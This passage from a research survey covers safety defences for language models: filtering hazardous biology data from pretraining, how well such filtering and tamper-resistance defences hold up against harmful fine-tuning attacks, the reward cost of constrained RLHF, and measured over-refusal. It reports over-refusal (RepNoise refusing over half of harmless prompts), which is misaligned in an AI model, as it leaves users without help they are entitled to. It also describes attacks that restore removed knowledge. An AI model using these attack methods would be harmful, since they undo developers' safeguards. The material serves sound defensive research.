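A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the web pages. It caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but around half of what it flagged was harmless. The two-stage version added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

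The next table gives accuracy before any attack. For the second column of figures, the researchers measured the probability the model gives each of the four possible answers, without showing it the answers together. This makes it harder for the model to guess from the wording of the options. Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests.

| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options scored separately | MMLU |
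|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strict, then two-stage for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did no better than chance, or barely better, on the harder biology test, and lost little or no general knowledge.

### How long does filtering hold?

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning better than models protected by *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text. They report a more than tenfold improvement over existing post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

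Each attack run still took only about 34 GPU hours, compared with roughly 15,600 to train one of the models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. Their attack dataset belongs to a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

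Rosati and colleagues got a much less favourable result for one of the same filtered models. At the highest learning rate they compared, the model passed 60% accuracy after about 126 steps. At a third of that rate, it was still below 50% after 510 steps, but other changes to the training settings brought it above 60% in around 200 steps.

The two studies measured different things, because O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on scientific papers, while Rosati and colleagues trained them on questions from the test itself. At six questions per step, 126 steps cover fewer than 800 questions. Yet the filtered model then scored 62%, above the 53% the unfiltered model scored on the full test without such training. So few questions probably did not replace all the missing knowledge, and the model may have learned patterns in how the test was written.

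O'Brien and colleagues had found such patterns. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three larger models scored 50% to 55% when they saw only the answers. The team therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models could answer this way. The quick recovery in the other study is weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge itself came back, but it shows that resistance to one kind of training may not carry over to another.

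Slow relearning is also an unreliable sign that knowledge is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model could be made to relearn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any data or changing its outputs. As with SpecDef, the form of the weights can affect training speed even when the knowledge they contain is unchanged, so it could account for some of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured.

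Glarou and Jaggi later tried to strengthen filtering in *DETER* (2026) by alternating ordinary training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To match a model trained on unfiltered data at predicting such text, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained only on filtered data. Suppressing the knowledge during pre-training also worked better than unlearning it afterwards.

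### What filtering cannot cover

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information from the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts could answer easily if given the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models also did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts.

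Filtering was less effective at changing general behaviour in earlier studies, which removed toxic or harmful text from training data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak, even after safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those studies, filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from few documents, whereas a model needs no specialised knowledge to be toxic or comply with harmful requests.

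The experiments were also limited to small models that had not been trained as chat assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. The biology questions were only a proxy for the ability to cause harm. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data, and these experiments can't show how often that would happen.

Developers can use filtering only when they train a new model. A developer who later finds a dangerous subject that the filter missed would have to repeat pre-training or fall back on unlearning.

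## What do safety constraints cost in reward and usefulness?

Safety constraints can have four drawbacks. RLHF under a limit on harm may reach a lower reward. A defence may also damage the model's general ability, make it refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), or make it harder to train for harmless purposes. These effects need to be measured separately, because a defence can do much more damage in one respect than in another. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, RepNoise lowered the model's score in school mathematics by 12 percentage points and the share of harmless requests it answered by 54 points. SEAM lowered them by 53 and 39 points respectively.

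### The price of a stricter limit

For every limit $d$ on expected cost, the RLHF objective (reward minus the KL penalty) has a highest reachable value, $V(d)$. Plotted against $d$, these values form a *frontier*. A policy can lie on the frontier or below it, but never above it. The Lagrange multiplier used in constrained RLHF is the slope of this curve:

$$V'(d)=\lambda$$

The multiplier is therefore the amount of the objective that a developer gives up for each unit the limit is tightened.

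In the earlier worked example, a safe answer earned a reward of 0 and an unsafe one earned 2, and limiting the unsafe answer to 5% required a multiplier of about 2.75. Tightening the limit from 5% to 4% lowers the best objective by 0.029, close to the multiplier times the change in the limit (2.75 × 0.01). Of that, 0.020 is lost reward and the rest is a larger KL penalty. The objective falls faster as the limit tightens. It drops by only 0.005 when the limit goes from 45% to 40%, but by 0.189 when it goes from 5% to zero. Multipliers from different papers can't be compared, because each reward model and cost model has its own arbitrary scale.

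For the reward alone, the formula for the best policy gives a different slope:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\,\mathbb{E}[c]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

The covariance and variance are computed over the policy's answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. If the more harmful answers to a prompt also earn more reward, the covariance is positive and a stricter limit lowers the reward. If reward and cost are unrelated, a slightly stricter limit does not lower the reward, and if safer answers earn more, it raises the reward.

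The worked example is the worst case because only the unsafe answer received any reward. Suppose the model could also give a safe answer with a reward of 2, and the reference model refuses 80% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 10% of the time. Limiting the unsafe answer to 5% then lowers the expected reward from 1.30 to 1.01. In the original example, which lacked this safe answer, the same limit lowered it from 0.90 to 0.10.

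Real data may be closer to the milder case. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the harmful questions used in many of the tests above, reports that the helpfulness reward was not significantly correlated with whether an answer was safe. However, the lack of a significant correlation across a whole dataset does not rule out a conflict between helpfulness and safety on the few prompts where it matters.

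### What constrained RLHF gave up

Safe RLHF improved both helpfulness and harmlessness over its starting model, Alpaca-7B. Dai and colleagues had people compare the models' answers and converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness, which by the usual formula means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, the leads were 245 and 268 points.

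Alpaca-7B had been through no RLHF, so almost any competent RLHF would have made it more helpful. The gain in helpfulness over Alpaca-7B therefore doesn't show that the constraint left helpfulness unreduced. The runs with fixed penalty weights are a fairer comparison. Low weights favoured helpfulness and high ones harmlessness, so there was a trade-off, even though the adaptive multiplier did better than any fixed weight. In the third round, when the model was already safe enough, training mostly raised the reward.

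Papers on later methods report gains over Safe RLHF on both measures. The table gives the share of prompts on which each method's answer won and lost; the rest were ties. HC-RLHF uses a statistical safety test, and CS-RLHF uses a fixed penalty. *BSO* describes SACPO as training for helpfulness first and then for safety.

| Method | Compared with | Judge | Helpfulness, won / lost | Harmlessness, won / lost |
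|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF, Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | GPT-4o mini | 55% / 30% | 46% / 29% |
| HC-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | Safe RLHF | GPT-4o mini | 57% / 29% | 49% / 33% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | People | 51% / 43% | 58% / 39% |
| CS-RLHF | SACPO | People | 59% / 39% | 47% / 43% |

With the same limit, HC-RLHF's safety margin can only rule out policies that Safe RLHF could have chosen, so it can't raise the best possible objective. HC-RLHF's gain in helpfulness could still arise if safer answers to these prompts also tend to be more useful, or if its training came closer to the frontier. Chittepu and colleagues trained HC-RLHF with RLOO, whereas Safe RLHF was designed around PPO, and the choice of algorithm may account for some of the difference. They also varied the limit from 0 down to −12 but reported only whether each model met it, so their results don't show how much the stricter limits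 reduced reward.

Liu and colleagues likewise report significantly higher rewards for Constrained DPO than for a Safe RLHF approach under the same constraint. In all these cases, the comparison model was imperfectly trained and fell short of the best achievable trade-off between reward and safety. Beating it on both is a real improvement, but is only weak evidence of how much reward a model already at the best trade-off would lose by becoming safer.

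In CS-RLHF, many answers to jailbreak prompts stayed above the harm threshold when the penalty weight varied between 3 and 10. With the weight fixed at 30, every answer was safe according to the method's own cost model, but many safe answers became less helpful. Training estimates the average cost from small batches, and a heavy penalty whenever a batch exceeds the limit by chance probably pushes the policy well inside that limit. In theory, a higher weight should not reduce helpfulness this way, because the penalty vanishes once the true average is within the limit.

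Pandit and colleagues also tested their two changes separately, with people judging the answers:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Each change alone made more answers safe but reduced the share of safe answers that were helpful. Together, the changes raised both measures. The prompts came from the team's own collection, which also supplied the cost model's training data, so the last row may overstate how well the method works. Dai and colleagues had instead found that using a safety classifier's scores as the cost improved harmlessness much less than their own cost model design did. The two classifiers had different training data, which may matter more than the form of the model.

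SafeDPO takes the strictest position in the trade-off between safety and helpfulness by allowing no unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues report competitive helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of safety comparisons, and tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. They acknowledge the drawback more openly in their conference slides, which describe safety of nearly 100% "at the cost of conservativeness".

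A developer can also balance reward against cost after training. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, does this while the model generates its answer, without changing the weights. Pandit and colleagues tried a simpler version, generating ten answers to each of 80 prompts and keeping the one with the best combined score. With Safe RLHF's model, 76 of the chosen answers were helpful, but only 44 were both safe and helpful. With CS-RLHF's model, 73 were helpful, only three fewer, and all 73 were also safe.

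### Lost ability

The drawbacks of implicit defences show up in ordinary tests of the model. Feng and colleagues applied five such defences to Qwen2.5-7B and tested the results before any attack. MATH is a harder mathematics test than GSM8K. The last two columns come from XSTest, which mixes 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous with 200 unsafe ones.

| Defence | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | Harmless prompts answered | Unsafe prompts answered |
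|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 70.4% | 57.2% | 98.4% | 30.0% |
| RepNoise | 77.0% | 66.8% | 50.2% | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| CTRAP | 60.2% | 45.0% | 27.6% | 80.0% | 17.0% |
| Booster | 69.0% | 53.2% | 44.2% | 75.6% | 12.0% |
| SEAM | 36.4% | 38.6% | 47.1% | 59.6% | 8.0% |
| TokenBuncher | 87.6% | 72.8% | 56.1% | 96.0% | 9.5% |

SEAM's row shows the risk of relying on one test, with a drop of 53 points on GSM8K but only 10 on MMLU-Pro. The SEAM paper had reported almost no loss of general ability on Llama-2. The loss also depends on the model, since SEAM lowered the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-3B by only 15 points.

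TokenBuncher lowered the model's score by at most about 2 points on any ability test. On creative thinking tasks, its scores for elaboration, flexibility, fluency and originality all stayed within 0.1 of the undefended model's, which were around 4. These tasks seem designed to check whether the method, which makes the model's answers to harmful prompts nearly identical, also makes the model less inventive elsewhere.

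This comparison comes from TokenBuncher's own paper, which used the rival methods' default settings, and those can be poor. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a weak attack. The tuned versions lost less ability than the defaults in five of six cases, even though the tuning aimed only to reduce harm. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for instance, Booster's loss on MMLU-Pro fell from 14 points to 8.

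The largest losses in TamperBench have more mundane causes than a conflict between safety and ability. The released TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In 22% of its replies, it didn't give the answer letter the test required, and often wrote out the text of an option instead. When a language model graded the replies by their content, the score rose to 24%. So about 6 of the 27 lost points came from formatting, and the other 21 came from wrong answers.

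CTRL, the defence that rewrites training data, lowered the Llama models' scores from around 40% to 8%. The defended model kept repeating answers from the examples in the prompt, but so did a model trained with ordinary SFT on the same mix of data without CTRL's rewriting. The damage therefore came from the data or the training settings, and a developer might avoid it without giving up protection. T-Vaccine did about as badly. Its model copied examples, stopped before giving an answer or, when the prompt contained no examples, refused too often. Its designers measured performance only after fine-tuning on a task, so they may not have seen the problem.

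### Refusing harmless requests

The easiest way to make a model look safe is to make it refuse too much. On Qwen2.5-7B, RepNoise eliminated compliance with unsafe prompts, but the model also refused more than half of the harmless ones. Harmless compliance fell by almost two percentage points for each point of reduction in unsafe compliance. TokenBuncher reduced unsafe compliance by about 20 points and harmless compliance by 2.4 points. SEAM did worst on Ministral-8B, where the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 96.8% to 17.6%.

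Feng and colleagues credit TokenBuncher's result to its KL penalty on harmless questions, which limits changes to the model's ordinary answers. The penalty used only 800 such questions. RepNoise would have ranked above TokenBuncher on this test if harmful score were the only measure, which is a good reason to distrust any defence paper that doesn't report over-refusal.

Constrained RLHF did better than most of these defences. By human judgement, Safe RLHF's model correctly handled 221 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and correctly refused 179 of its 200 unsafe ones. CS-RLHF's model correctly handled 225 and refused 191, so it was safer and also slightly less prone to over-refusal.

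The result is surprisingly good for Safe RLHF, given the flaws Pandit and colleagues found in its cost model. On 1,000 labelled answers, the cost model flagged all 534 unsafe ones but recognised only 44 of the 466 safe ones. Words such as "dangerous" or "unethical" could raise an answer's cost even when the answer was a refusal. Overall accuracy was 58%, which is hard to reconcile with the 86% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own test data. If the lower figure is right, a developer who used this cost model would penalise many safe answers with no gain in safety.

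What counts as over-refusal also depends on who labels the answers. Pandit and colleagues labelled any answer that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's stated purpose. Under this rule, a useful answer to a nurse with a good reason to ask about lethal doses could count as a safety failure, and a refusal could count as a success.

### Can a defended model still learn?

Feng and colleagues tested trainability on Qwen2.5-3B with three kinds of harmless training, after applying TokenBuncher:

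- SFT on 5,000 worked solutions to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by combining others
- RL on GSM8K
- DPO on 10,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

In the first two, the defended and undefended models improved at about the same pace. The RL result is more informative because TokenBuncher is designed to remove the variety that RL learns from. It evidently does this on harmful prompts but not on mathematics.

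The TokenBuncher paper reports that the defence still worked after DPO, but not whether DPO improved the model, so it remains unclear whether a defended model can still benefit from DPO. The paper recommends finishing RLHF before applying TokenBuncher. This is sensible for a first release, but developers often do more RLHF later.

Countdown and GSM8K are far from the subjects the defence covers, and the DPO test, which came closer, didn't measure learning. If a security company wanted to train a model on malware analysis, or a hospital wanted to train one on toxicology, the model would have to learn from prompts that TokenBuncher has made it almost certain to refuse. RL would then have little to reward, for the same reason that harmful RL does. The loss of trainability is probably concentrated in these subjects, where tests on number games and school mathematics can't detect it.

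Other defences interfere more broadly with harmless training. SpecDef blocks it altogether. Among explicit defences, the KL penalty in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments stopped a model from learning arithmetic with the operators swapped.

### Reasoning training and refusals

Developers increasingly use RL to improve reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. If the training prompts include nothing harmful, the objective neither rewards compliance with harmful requests nor penalises it. Refusals can still change, because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. SFT on harmless instructions weakens refusals, apparently in part because it trains the model to comply with whatever it is asked. Rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems does not do this, so we might expect RL on mathematics to weaken refusals less.

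The available results are mixed on whether reasoning training weakens refusals. Feng and colleagues trained their defended model with ordinary RL on GSM8K and then with harmful RL, and its harmful score on HarmBench was still only 0.25%. The reasoning training had therefore not weakened its refusals enough for an attacker to exploit. But the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave unsafe answers to 24.8% of HarmBench requests before any attack, compared with 7.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

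The two comparisons differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of RL. The first model had TokenBuncher's protection before its reasoning training, and a short run on school mathematics is a mild test. The second learned to reason by SFT on another model's written reasoning, without RL, and started from different weights than the model it is compared with. Its higher score could come from the reasoning data, the starting point or less safety training. A controlled test would start with two copies of one undefended model, train only one further on reasoning, and give both the same harmful requests.

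Firmer refusals can lower reasoning scores, depending on the method used to train them. On Qwen2.5-7B, TokenBuncher raised the MATH score slightly, from 70.4% to 72.8%, while CTRAP lowered it to 45.0% and SEAM to 38.6%. TokenBuncher trains mainly on answers the model writes itself and penalises any change on harmless questions. CTRAP and SEAM are designed to make the model collapse under harmful training, and some of that fragility seems to affect its mathematics even before an attack. The method also mattered in Kaczér and colleagues' small test of RL on mathematics, where the persona vector reduced performance and interleaving did not.

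However, these scores come from ordinary chat models. A tendency to stop early could reduce performance more in a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

On some prompts, the answer that earns the reward is also the harmful one. The covariance above is then positive, and for any policy on the frontier, reducing harm lowers reward. Better algorithms can bring a model up to the frontier but not beyond it.

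On other prompts, a constraint can leave reward and usefulness unchanged. If all the answers to a prompt have the same cost $c_0$, the penalty multiplies each answer's weight by the same factor, $e^{-\lambda c_0/\beta}$. The factor cancels when the weights are converted to probabilities, so the best policy for that prompt is the same with or without the constraint. A limit on harm therefore need not change how a model solves equations or plans a holiday.

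Most of the losses on harmless tasks are avoidable in principle, because they come from cost models that penalise alarming words, from safety training that also affects harmless tasks through shared weights, and from defences that damage the model's general abilities. TokenBuncher's small losses suggest that much of this is also avoidable in practice, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

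The hard cases are requests where the same answer would help a toxicologist and a poisoner. A cost model whose only inputs are the prompt and the answer has to assign the same cost in both cases, so any limit strict enough to block the poisoner will also block the toxicologist. Pandit and colleagues suggest adding a component that detects the user's intent, but have not built one. It would have to rely on what users say about themselves, and a poisoner could claim to be a toxicologist.
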